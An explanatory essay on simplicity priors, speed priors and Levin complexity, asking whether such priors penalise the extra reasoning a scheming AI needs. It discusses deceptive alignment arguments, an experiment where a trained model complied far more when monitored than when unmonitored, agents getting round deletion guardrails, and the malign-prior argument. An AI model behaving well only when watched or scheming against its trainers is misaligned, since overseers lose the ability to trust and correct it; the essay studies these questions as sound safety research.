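# Speed priors, simplicity priors and time-bounded complexity, and whether they penalise strategic reasoning

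## Why a prior decides between two programs that behave alike in training

A simplicity prior gives rival explanations of some data more initial weight the shorter they are to write down. A speed prior penalises slow explanations as well as long ones. Both belong to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information an object holds by the length of the computer programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff founded the study of simplicity priors in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin and later Jürgen Schmidhuber added running time.

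These priors matter to AI safety because training does not fully determine what kind of system it produces. Developers reward a system for its outputs, so two systems with the same outputs in training earn the same reward, even if they produce those outputs for different reasons and would behave differently later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a harmless example in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* An image classifier is trained on two kinds of shape, one always blue and the other always red, and is then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. It classifies them by colour, although a rule based on shape would have done exactly as well in training, so the preference for colour came from the learner. Machine learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and a prior is its mathematical counterpart.

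### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine after reading a suitable string of bits, called a program. A laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, and a file of code on it would be a program.

Once we choose a universal machine, we can write every rule that a computer could follow, from "always answer yes" to a chess engine, as a program, which is a string of 0s and 1s. The program's length is called its description length. On each input, the program either stops after a definite number of steps or runs forever. A hypothesis is a rule that a learner may adopt, written as such a program.

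### What the data can move

A learner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data, and its posterior is the weight it gives each one afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior and the data. As the computer scientist Marcus Hutter stresses in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the probability axioms determine how to update a prior but not which prior to start with.

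Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Nothing favours one value over the other, so each gets a prior of one half. A head is twice as probable if the value is 2/3, so a single head moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of 2/3. Ten heads in a row would move them to 1,024 to 1.

A third hypothesis is a changeable coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 for its first thousand tosses and 1/3 from then on. The steady 2/3 coin and the changeable one give every sequence of those thousand tosses the same probability, so someone who began by thinking the changeable coin a hundred times less likely than the steady one will still think so after the thousandth toss.

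For hypotheses A and B and data D, Bayes' rule gives P(A | D) = P(A) × P(D | A) / P(D), and likewise for B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(D):

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by a factor that compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. If both gave the data the same probability, that factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

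Suppose the data is a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and each program gives one fixed answer per input. A program then gives the data probability 1 if it gets every answer right and 0 if it makes any mistake. Training eliminates the programs that make mistakes and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. More data can shift the odds between two surviving programs only if it includes an input on which they differ, and such an input may not appear until after deployment.

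A learner need not commit to one surviving program. Hutter's predictor keeps them all and averages their forecasts by weight. But on the first input where the surviving programs disagree, the average leans towards the answer with more weight, which again depends on the prior.

### Scheming and its extra reasoning

Safety researchers worry about pairs of programs that behave alike in training but have different motives. Scheming is behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines it somewhat more tightly, so that a schemer understands its training process and aims at high reward in order to gain power for itself or other AIs afterwards. He put the chance of this at about 25% for goal-directed systems capable of it and trained by ordinary methods. Much of the older literature calls the same thing deceptive alignment. Current usage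 can be looser, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies the word to any covert misalignment, including coding agents that get round guardrails against deleting files. The narrower sense is the one that matters for priors, because it describes a system whose good behaviour in training is the product of a plan.

Such a plan takes some reasoning. The system has to get from "I want this later" to "I should do well now", which means knowing what its trainers reward and what they would change if it did badly. It also has to check whether it is still in training or has a real chance to defect. Carlsmith thinks this check is the more onerous part, since developers may set traps that look like real chances. A system could perhaps store the conclusion "do well in training" permanently, using some space, but it may have to repeat the check for a real chance again and again. Some schemers might also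 sabotage their developers' work during training, but that would usually reduce their reward, so it falls outside the case of two programs with the same outputs.

A schemer may be a shorter program than an honest system. Nearly any long-term goal will lead it to behave well in training, so it can have the shortest such goal, while the honest system must have the trainers' actual aim written into it. But the schemer is slower to run, because it must reason its way to behaviour that the honest system produces directly. In the informal dispute over which difference matters more, Hubinger expects it to be the schemer's shorter length, while Carlsmith guesses that it is the extra reasoning.

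In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) further trained the language model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time and to treat rules as means to an end. They also taught it how oversight works, without ever showing it examples of scheming. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning, for example as a sales agent whose company wants every customer on the expensive plan. Every rewarded episode was monitored, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" scored the same. Across three such environments, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was between 1 and 18 percentage points before the reinforcement learning and between 43 and 95 afterwards.

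Bayes' rule gives a rough account of that result. Before reinforcement learning, the model mostly ignored the company's rules. In the sales task, it complied in 9.9% of monitored episodes and in none of the unmonitored ones. Reward eliminated the policy of ignoring the rule. Because the model's existing compliance depended almost entirely on being watched, most of the weight shifted to the policy of complying only when watched. The account is loose because these figures imply a compliance gap above 90 points in every environment, but the gap in one was 43 points.

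A control model without the implanted traits, after the same reinforcement learning, showed no such dependence on oversight in two of the three environments. So most of the difference came from the traits the model had before reinforcement learning. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues deliberately implanted those traits, and they chose the task wording partly for how much scheming it elicited. Their result is evidence that a prior can decide between such policies, but it provides little evidence about which policy ordinary training would favour. They also did not measure the length or runtime of either policy.

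Other researchers apply the same two-part picture to ordinary training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines selection for behaviour with "implicit priors" over patterns of thought, and Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* counts schemers among several kinds of system that behave about equally well in training. No training run literally performs Bayes' rule over programs, and the analogy holds best if training tends to end at the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view in 2022, but he thought there was a real possibility that the route matters a great deal. If it does, the order in which a system acquires its traits could matter more than any property of the finished program.

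Equal fit is also an assumption. If the extra reasoning distracts a schemer from its task, it will do slightly worse, and the data will count directly against it. One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that slowness counts against a pattern of thought only if it lowers reward, which makes it a selection pressure rather than a prior. Small differences in fit add up. If one program gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.98, the first gains a factor of more than 25,000 on the second after 1,000 examples. A prior decides between two programs only where training does not register the difference or is too weak to act on it.

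### A pair of programs with numbers

The two programs below illustrate what the various measures imply. Both programs and all their figures are invented.

The direct program does what its trainers want without reasoning about why. It is 10,020 bits long and takes 10^9 steps on each input. The strategic program gives the same outputs throughout training, but it also reasons about whether behaving well serves its own goal. It is 10,000 bits long and takes 1.01 × 10^9 steps on each input, 1% more than the direct program.

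These figures are plausible. Carlsmith's toy estimate is that deciding to play along would use about 0.1% of a network's serial computation, so 1% is a fairly high figure for strategic reasoning. He also reckons that specifying the trainers' goal, for a system that already has the concept, takes at most about 50 bits more than specifying the simplest goal a schemer could have, so a gap of 20 bits is within range.

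This saving in program length is contested, however. It could be close to zero, and the strategic program could well be longer, since strategic reasoning may need code of its own. Two variants therefore accompany the base case: one in which the programs have equal length, and one in which the strategic program is 20 bits longer. The saving also depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter explains that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program for any object by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be 20 bits or more.

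### From costs to odds

To turn such figures into a prior one needs a rule that converts a cost into a weight. All the measures to come fit one form:

weight = 2^(-cost)

When the cost is a program's length, the weight 2^(-cost) can be read as a probability. If a universal machine's input bits come from tossing a fair coin, the chance that they spell out a particular program of n bits is 2^(-n). As long as no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, as the weights in a prior should. Hutter's universal prior has this form, and the cost of a hypothesis is the length of its shortest program.

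If a prior penalises one program d bits less than another, the odds in favour of the first are 2^d to 1. One bit doubles the odds, ten bits multiply them by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. With length as the only penalty, the running example works out as follows.

| Case | Direct program | Strategic program | Prior odds, strategic to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10,020 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 |
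| Equal length | 10,020 bits | 10,020 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Strategic program longer | 10,020 bits | 10,040 bits | 1 to 1,048,576 |

For programs ten thousand bits long, a shift of forty bits is enough to move the odds from a million to one in favour of the strategic program to a million to one against it. Hubinger also uses bits to measure how far "underwater" developers are, meaning how strongly training leans towards the deceptive system. He suggests that developers might make up ten bits with fairly modest methods, while ten thousand bits could mean rebuilding the way they train.

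One can write any prior in the form 2^(-cost) by defining a hypothesis's cost as minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight. Low cost then just means high probability, so saying that training favours low-cost programs explains nothing. Carlsmith warns against the same circularity in talk of simplicity. A cost measure is informative only if somebody can calculate it without knowing the prior's weights.

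There are four such counts. The first is length alone. The second combines length with runtime, and its result depends on the exchange rate, the number of bits that a given increase in runtime is worth. Levin complexity and Schmidhuber's speed prior are the main examples. The other two replace the program with a circuit, a fixed network of simple logic gates, and count either its gates or its depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. In the base case, the strategic program is 20 bits shorter and 1% slower, and the measures give different weights to these two differences.

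## Priors that count only the length of a program

The oldest way to charge for a program is by its length alone. It rests on an idea that Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin each reached independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a universal machine U,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of program p in bits.

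A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because most strings have no short program. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

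The definition does not include running time. A program that finishes in a second and one that runs for longer than the age of the universe get the same prior weight if they have the same length.

### From lengths to the Solomonoff prior

The weights 2^(-|p|) can serve as a prior only if their sum is finite. If every bit string were a valid program, the sum would be infinite, because the 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(-n), would add 1 to it for every n.

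A prior that gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^-n can keep the total weight from exceeding 1 by allowing no valid program to be the beginning of another. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free, and the limit on its total weight is the Kraft inequality. The limit holds because a run of coin tosses can begin with at most one valid program, so the weights are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. Adding 01, which begins with 0, would break the rule and raise the total to 1.25.

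Solomonoff used these weights to predict sequences. His prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = sum of 2^(-|p|) over programs p whose output begins with x

The machine reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase its output, and its programs may run forever. The sum leaves out any program that extends a shorter one that already prints x, so no program in the sum is a prefix of another. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input bits come from coin tosses. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) / M(x).

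A string can have a high weight because one short program prints it or because many longer ones do, but short programs usually contribute most of the weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) states that -log2 M(x) = K(x), up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to slightly less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure.

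Training data fits this scheme if we write it as a sequence of inputs and correct answers and ask only for predictions of the answers. The odds in the running example then depend on length alone, as before. They are 2^20 to 1 in favour of the strategic program in the base case, even if the two programs are equally long, and 2^20 to 1 against the strategic program if it is 20 bits longer. These odds would be the same if the strategic program were a trillion times slower instead of 1% slower. This prior penalises strategic reasoning only if it takes extra code.

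Because M is a sum, the number of programs of each kind also matters. If strategic reasoning works equally well with 1,024 different goals, and each goal gives a program of 10,020 bits, those programs together outweigh a single direct program of the same length by 1,024 to 1.

### What the prior guarantees

The main theorem about M follows from a property called dominance. Take any hypothesis that a computer could use to assign probabilities to sequences, and let w be its weight in the prior. M(x) is a weighted sum over all such hypotheses, so it is at least as large as this one's contribution:

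M(x) ≥ w × (the probability that the hypothesis gives x)

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this inequality to bound prediction errors. Let a forecaster's loss be log2(1/q) bits when it gave probability q to what actually happened, so that confident mistakes produce large losses. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that M's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log2(1/w) bits, on any sequence of any length. If the direct program gives all the right answers, M's total loss is at most 10,020 bits. Hutter proves that, for sequences without randomness, the probabilities that M gives to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite sequence. For the direct program, this bound is about 6,945.

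This is a strong guarantee, but it does not limit when the errors happen. Suppose the first input on which the two programs disagree arrives after deployment, and the direct program's answer is right. In the base case, M puts odds of about a million to one on the strategic program's answer. That mistake uses about 20 of the 10,020 bits of loss that the theorem allows. If someone then reveals the correct answer, the strategic program drops out of the sum. The theorem therefore allows a confident error the first time the two programs differ, which may be the time that matters if the worry is scheming.

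### The choice of machine

K and M both depend on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof is that U can run any of V's programs with an interpreter for V placed in front of it, and c is the length of that interpreter. The same interpreter works for every string, so c does not depend on x.

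Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring this is depends on the order of the choices. If we fix two machines first, the complexities per symbol that they assign converge as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that assign it complexities as far apart as we like.

This happens easily in the running example. Let V be a machine that runs the direct program if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise treats the remaining bits as U would. V is universal, and no program is more than one bit longer on V than on U. But on V the direct program takes one bit and the strategic program takes 10,001, so the odds are 2^10,000 to 1 in favour of the direct program. A much less contrived change could close a gap of 20 bits, such as using a programming language with a built-in command for what the trainers want, or making many smaller changes in vocabulary.

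There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would exclude V, though V may look like a cheat. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares a natural machine with a "gruesome" one on which ten zeros followed by ones is a simpler sequence than zeros forever. After ten zeros, the prior based on the natural machine predicts another zero, while the prior based on the gruesome machine predicts a one. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any given continuation. They answer that the effect of the choice of machine fades as the sequence grows, and that any sequence can be made long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

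That answer works only when the data can distinguish between the hypotheses. The direct program and the strategic one fit the training data equally well, so any advantage that the choice of machine gave one of them remains.

Sterkenburg also describes a theorem that undermines the usual reading of M as a mathematical Occam's razor. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights over the same large class of hypotheses. The guarantee comes from dominance, which every such choice has, and he doubts that simplicity adds anything to the explanation. So the claim that a simplicity prior favours the strategic program is incomplete without a specified machine.

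### Why nobody can compute it, and what people do instead

No program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is above a million bits. This second program needs only the first program, a few extra lines and the number one million, so it could be far shorter than a million bits. It would then print a string that, by its own calculation, no program of that length can print. (If the first program is itself very long, a number larger than a million produces the same contradiction.)

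One can approach K from above by running every program for a little longer in each round and keeping the shortest that has printed the string so far. The estimate can only fall, but one can never be sure that it has stopped falling, because some shorter program may still be running. One can approach M from below in a similar way, but its predictions are ratios of two such values, and Sterkenburg proves that these ratios cannot be approached from one side even in this sense.

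The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more general obstacle. Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. One can build such a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, and the sequence is computable because the predictor is. Neth uses this result to argue that two common defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. Defenders say that the choice of machine matters little because all Solomonoff priors converge in the long run, and they answer the objection that these priors are uncomputable by pointing out that approximations exist. But each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences, so they need not converge.

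The practical counterpart of the idea is minimum description length, or MDL. Hutter lists codes of this type among the computable stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, together with file-compression methods. Instead of searching all programs on a universal machine, a statistician fixes a code for some limited family of hypotheses and picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data given the hypothesis.

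Suppose a coin gives 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Writing out the tosses takes 1,000 bits. Encoding them with a code designed for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time takes about 881 bits, and stating the 70% to the nearest percentage point takes about 7 more. The total of 888 bits is less than 1,000, so MDL favours the biased coin. A hypothesis that specified every toss would leave nothing to encode, but stating it would take 1,000 bits.

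By Bayes' rule, if each hypothesis has prior weight 2^(-L(H)) and gives the data probability 2^(-L(D | H)), the hypothesis with the shortest total description has the highest posterior weight. The direct and strategic programs both reproduce the training answers perfectly, so L(D | H) is zero for each, and in the base case MDL selects the strategic program because it is 20 bits shorter. MDL is computable, but it does not penalise a hypothesis for its running time, and the statistician still has to choose the code.

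### Are schemers shorter to write down?

If only length counts, the question is whether a schemer's program really is shorter than an honest system's. Hubinger's case that it is, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, has five premises:

- Training tends to find the algorithm that takes the least code to write down, whatever route training follows.
- Any system that performs well enough must understand the world, including what its trainers want. Every candidate therefore has essentially the same world model.
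- Every candidate also needs essentially the same procedure for working out how to reach a goal.
- An honest system's goal must contain the training objective, or at least directions for finding it. A schemer's goal can be the simplest long-term aim there is, such as collecting gold coins.
- A schemer needs no stored instructions for behaving well, because it can derive them from its goal and its world model every time it runs.

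The schemer's code is therefore shorter. The gap widens as the training objective becomes more complicated, because the honest system's goal gets longer while the schemer's stays the same length.

The last premise depends on the prior ignoring runtime. An audience member objected that a schemer must be more complex because it has both its own goals and a model of training. Hubinger replied that it uses more computation but needs no more code. A neural network's weights are the fixed numbers that training sets, and its activations are temporary values it calculates anew for each input. Hubinger says the schemer's conclusion about what its trainers want is in the activations, so it adds nothing to the length of the program.

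The premises about shared parts are open to doubt, since strategic reasoning may need code of its own, as Carlsmith suggests. Robert Kirk argued, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, that the honest system can also reuse parts it already has. A schemer pursues the training objective as a means, so its world model must contain a full specification of that objective and some way of referring to it. An honest system with the same world model can make that reference its goal, and then the two goals may be about equally long. Kirk also doubted that a long-term goal adds little to the program's length, because the system must be able to represent the long term and plan for it.

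Carlsmith also asks which notion of simplicity the argument relies on. Hubinger means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in an ordinary programming language, which brings back the problem of choosing a machine. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses to encode the algorithm. Parameters are a resource that training has to allocate, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other purposes, which could raise reward. But an algorithm that is short in Python may still take many parameters to encode.

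He then estimates how large the saving could be. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to know what its trainers are looking for. The saving depends on how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the network already has into a goal.

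Hubinger sometimes describes this as a pointer to a place in the world model. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is item 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi is item 125,355, so their addresses take about 4 and 17 bits to write. A schemer could have whichever suitable goal has the shortest address, but the saving is small. Carlsmith gets his figure of 50 bits because, even if the network has 2^50 concepts, an average address needs no more than that. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits are one twenty-billionth of the network.

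Fifty bits is a negligible share of a network, but under the Solomonoff prior a 50-bit difference in length changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith's estimate therefore weakens Hubinger's conclusion only if training favours simplicity much less steeply than 2^(-length). Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity. Experiments in which networks favour simple functions do not by themselves establish how steep the preference is.

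A steep preference for short programs would also mean that, if training reliably found the shortest one, any schemer it produced should have the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that never came up in training. Carlsmith's example is a system trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen. He doubts this prediction. If it is wrong, either the preference for simplicity is weaker than the argument needs or the route training takes matters more.

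None of this shows that schemers are longer programs. Carlsmith still thinks schemers' goals are probably simpler, other things being equal. But neither side has measured the length of any such program, and the disputed quantities are large enough to produce any of the three cases in the running example.

### Short programs that contain agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered an extreme consequence of ignoring runtime when he argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign". Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The second program needs far more computation but may be shorter, because the universe may have had a simpler beginning than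 the room has now. A third program might simulate a different universe, with simpler laws than ours, in which somebody is simulating us.

The inhabitants of that other universe may have their own aims, and if they realise that people elsewhere make predictions by weighting programs, they have a reason to influence those predictions. They could find a place in their universe where a short program would read its output, and put accurate predictions there until that program gained enough weight. When an important decision depended on the prediction, they could change it to serve their aims.

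Xu estimates how short such a program could be from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He allows about 16 bytes for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He thinks the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits them must be about that long. The simulated agents can also concentrate on people who use a version of the prior that favours their universe, and on decisions that matter, instead of trying to predict well everywhere. Xu guesses that this is worth a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

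Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malign need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because the agents inside it work out the strategy while it runs and nobody has to write the change of behaviour into the program. Hubinger's schemer saves length in the same way, by reasoning its way to good behaviour that an honest system has to store.

The numbers are guesses, and several depend on the machine. Xu's figure for the Game of Life rules is the shortest he found in any programming language, and his answers range from 6 to 96 bytes. He argues for taking the minimum because the agents would target whichever versions of the prior favour them. As a defence, he suggests letting some historical detail that is very hard to simulate determine the machine.

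Other objections concern what the agents could do. The simplest places to read output from, such as cells sampled before any life has evolved, may be beyond their control. Christiano answers that an honest simulation of a person also needs a complicated instruction for finding the right spot, so malign programs are not alone in facing this difficulty. The agents would also have to supply the computing power to simulate other universes, even though the prior does not penalise them for using it. Agents with opposing aims may also cancel each other out.

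The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable but the agents live inside computable programs, so they can neither use the prior nor simulate anyone who does. A reply in the discussion is that the agents need only an algorithm more efficient than the one making the outer prediction, and that problems very often have algorithms that differ widely in efficiency. This reply saves the malign prior argument for practical approximations to the prior, if such a gap in efficiency exists in the case at hand.

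Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a different doubt. If the prior reasons correctly and concludes that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it too, so there is no attack. As the title indicates, Wyeth has since moved some way towards Christiano's view. Carlsmith gives little or no weight to arguments about unlimited searches over all programs when judging real training.

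A long review posted under Xu's essay argues that the problem could arise beyond the Solomonoff prior, including under speed priors and in neural networks, because it requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which simulators are likely. Xu is more hopeful that a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time would help, since a universe must run for a very long time before it contains anyone who could interfere.

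## Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of runtime to length

Leonid Levin's measure adds running time to the cost of a program. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min over programs p of { |p| + log2 t(p,x) }

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Programs that never print x do not count. A 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps costs about 1,020 bits, and one that runs for a billion steps costs about 1,030. Doubling a program's running time costs one bit, as much as making the program one bit longer. At this exchange rate, the strategic program's 1% of extra steps costs about 0.014 bits.

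Factoring illustrates how Kt differs from K. Given the product of two 1,000-bit primes, a short program can recover the primes by trying every possible divisor, so their Kolmogorov complexity given the product is tiny. But the program may have to try about 2^1,000 divisors, which adds about 1,000 bits under Kt, as many as it takes to write out one of the primes. Faster factoring methods reduce this to something over a hundred bits, and no known method makes it negligible.

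Unlike K, Kt is computable. Every string x has a program that contains x and prints it, so Kt(x) is never much more than |x| + log2 |x|. Any program with a lower total of length and log runtime must finish within a time limit we can work out in advance. We can therefore find Kt(x) by running every short enough program up to that limit and ignoring those still running, because their totals are already too high.

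### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm comes from universal search, a method that Levin announced in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of length |p| a share of 2^(-|p|) of the time, and stops when one of them prints a correct solution. Each program's share equals its weight in the Solomonoff prior.

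*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the search in phases. In phase i, every program p of length at most i runs for 2^(i-|p|) steps. In phase 10, a 10-bit program runs for one step, a 9-bit program for two steps and a 3-bit program for 128 steps. In phase 11, the allowances double and 11-bit programs get their first step.

A program of length l that needs t steps finishes in the first phase that allows it t steps. This requires 2^(i-l) ≥ t, or

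i ≥ l + log2 t

The right-hand side is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which is the quantity Kt minimises. So Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which the search first prints x. The logarithm appears because each program's time allowance doubles from one phase to the next.

If every bit string is a program, there are 2^l programs of length l, and in phase i each of them gets 2^(i-l) steps. The programs of each length therefore use 2^i steps together. Phase i covers i lengths, so it takes i × 2^i steps in all.

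In this invented example, the task is to find a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91. On our machine, the program 1 prints 3 after one step, the program 01 prints 13 after eight steps, and the program 110 prints 7 after two steps. These step counts include checking the answer. All other programs run forever without printing anything.

| Phase | Steps per 1-bit program | Steps per 2-bit program | Steps per 3-bit program | Steps per 4-bit program | Total steps in phase |
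|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

In phase 1, the program 1 prints 3, which does not divide 91, so the search continues. In phase 3, the program 110 gets one step but needs two. In phase 4 it gets two, prints 7, and the search stops after at most 98 steps. The program 01 also solves the problem and is one bit shorter, but it would not have finished until phase 5, because its length plus the logarithm of its runtime is 2 + log2 8 = 5, compared with 3 + log2 2 = 4 for 110.

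### An optimal search with an enormous constant

Universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor. Suppose a program of length l solves every instance of a problem and takes t steps on a given instance. The search runs this program to completion by phase l + log2 t, rounded up. If the programs are prefix-free, the Kraft inequality limits phase i to 2^i steps instead of i × 2^i, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps. The factor 4 × 2^l depends only on the program's length and does not grow with the size of the instance.

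Universal search works even if nobody knows the best program. If a fast factoring algorithm exists that no one has discovered, universal search already factors numbers at the same speed, apart from a constant factor.

That constant grows exponentially with the length of the program. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the slowdown as 2^l for a best program of length l. The slowdown is about 10^30 for a 100-bit program and has more than 3,000 digits for one as long as the direct program.

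Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives another example of how large a hidden constant can be. A cruder search numbers all the programs and gives program k one step in every 2^k. It is slower than the search in phases by at most a constant factor, because the search in phases is itself one of the numbered programs. Yet it slows program k by a factor of 2^k, while sharing time by length would slow it by a factor of only about k, since program k is about log2 k bits long.

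Hutter also found an algorithm that reduces the multiplicative factor to 5 for problems where one can prove that a program is correct and prove a limit on its running time. The algorithm searches through proofs as well as programs, which adds a fixed delay. Schmidhuber points out in *The New AI* that this delay may be huge, and that either the multiplicative factor or the delay can make universal search infeasible in practice.

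Whether a program fits training data can also be checked, by running it on the training inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones. A learner that used universal search would reach candidate programs in order of length plus log2 of running time, and would keep the first that fitted. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights of one network a little at a time, so any claim that it favours programs of low Kt needs separate evidence.

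### What makes Kt special

Universal search explains why one might use length plus log time, but other formulas might work as well. Levin (1984) gave a reason to prefer this one in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. Using natural logarithms, he showed that an algorithm can list all strings x with Kt(x) = n in time e^n, and stated that Kt is the smallest function with this property, up to a constant factor. With base-2 logarithms the time is 2^n, and one phase of universal search produces such a list.

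No other function f can be much smaller than Kt if we can list all the strings with f(x) = n within 2^n steps. The list then has at most 2^n strings, so n bits are enough to state a string's position on it. A program that contains the listing algorithm, the number n and the position can generate the list and print the string. The program is about n bits long and the logarithm of its running time is also about n, so Kt(x) is at most about 2n, plus a small term for the listing algorithm and the number n.

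The same reasoning shows how hard it is to produce a string of high Kt. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the example of printing an n-bit string whose Kt is at least n/10. No single algorithm can do this for every n in much less than exponential time, because the output of a short, fast program has low Kt. An exponential-time algorithm can do it by listing everything that programs of up to n/10 bits print within exponential time and choosing an n-bit string missing from the list.

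### Other ways to count time

Several other measures combine length and time differently. In the table, p is a program that prints x in t steps unless otherwise noted, and r is a string of random bits.

| Measure | Formula | Price of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Kt(x) | smallest length(p) + log2 t | one bit per doubling |
| K^t(x) | smallest length(p), if p prints x within a fixed limit of t steps | nothing up to the limit |
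| KT(x) | smallest length(p) + t, if p prints any requested bit of x within t steps | one bit per step |
| Logical depth of x, with slack s | smallest t, if length(p) ≤ K(x) + s | the measure is the time itself |
| rKt(x) | smallest length(p) + log2 t, if p uses random bits and prints x with probability at least 2/3 | one bit per doubling |
| pK^t(x) | smallest k such that K^t(x given r) ≤ k for at least 2/3 of all r | nothing up to the limit |

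K^t excludes programs that take more than t steps and ignores differences in speed among the rest. Levin complexity, Kt(x), is the smallest value of K^t(x) + log2 t over all choices of t.

Complexity theorists mostly use K^t to study cryptography. MINKT is the problem of deciding, given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, whether K^t(x) ≤ s. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly, since we can check a proposed program by running it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that no fast algorithm solves MINKT if secure one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of modern encryption depends on them. The corresponding problem for Kt can be solved in exponential time, but nobody has proved that it has no fast algorithm.

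KT adds the time itself instead of its logarithm. Printing all of x takes at least |x| steps, which would outweigh any saving in program length, so KT only requires a program to print any single bit of x on request. The machine can jump to any part of the program without reading the rest. Researchers use KT mainly to study circuits, because it grows with the size of the smallest circuit that computes the bits of x.

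Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, reverses the roles of length and runtime by measuring how quickly a program close to the shortest possible can produce x. (The formula in the table is one of several versions.) A string of a million ones is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. A deep string has a short program, but every program nearly that short takes a long time to run. Bennett wanted to measure how much computation goes into producing an object, which length alone does not show.

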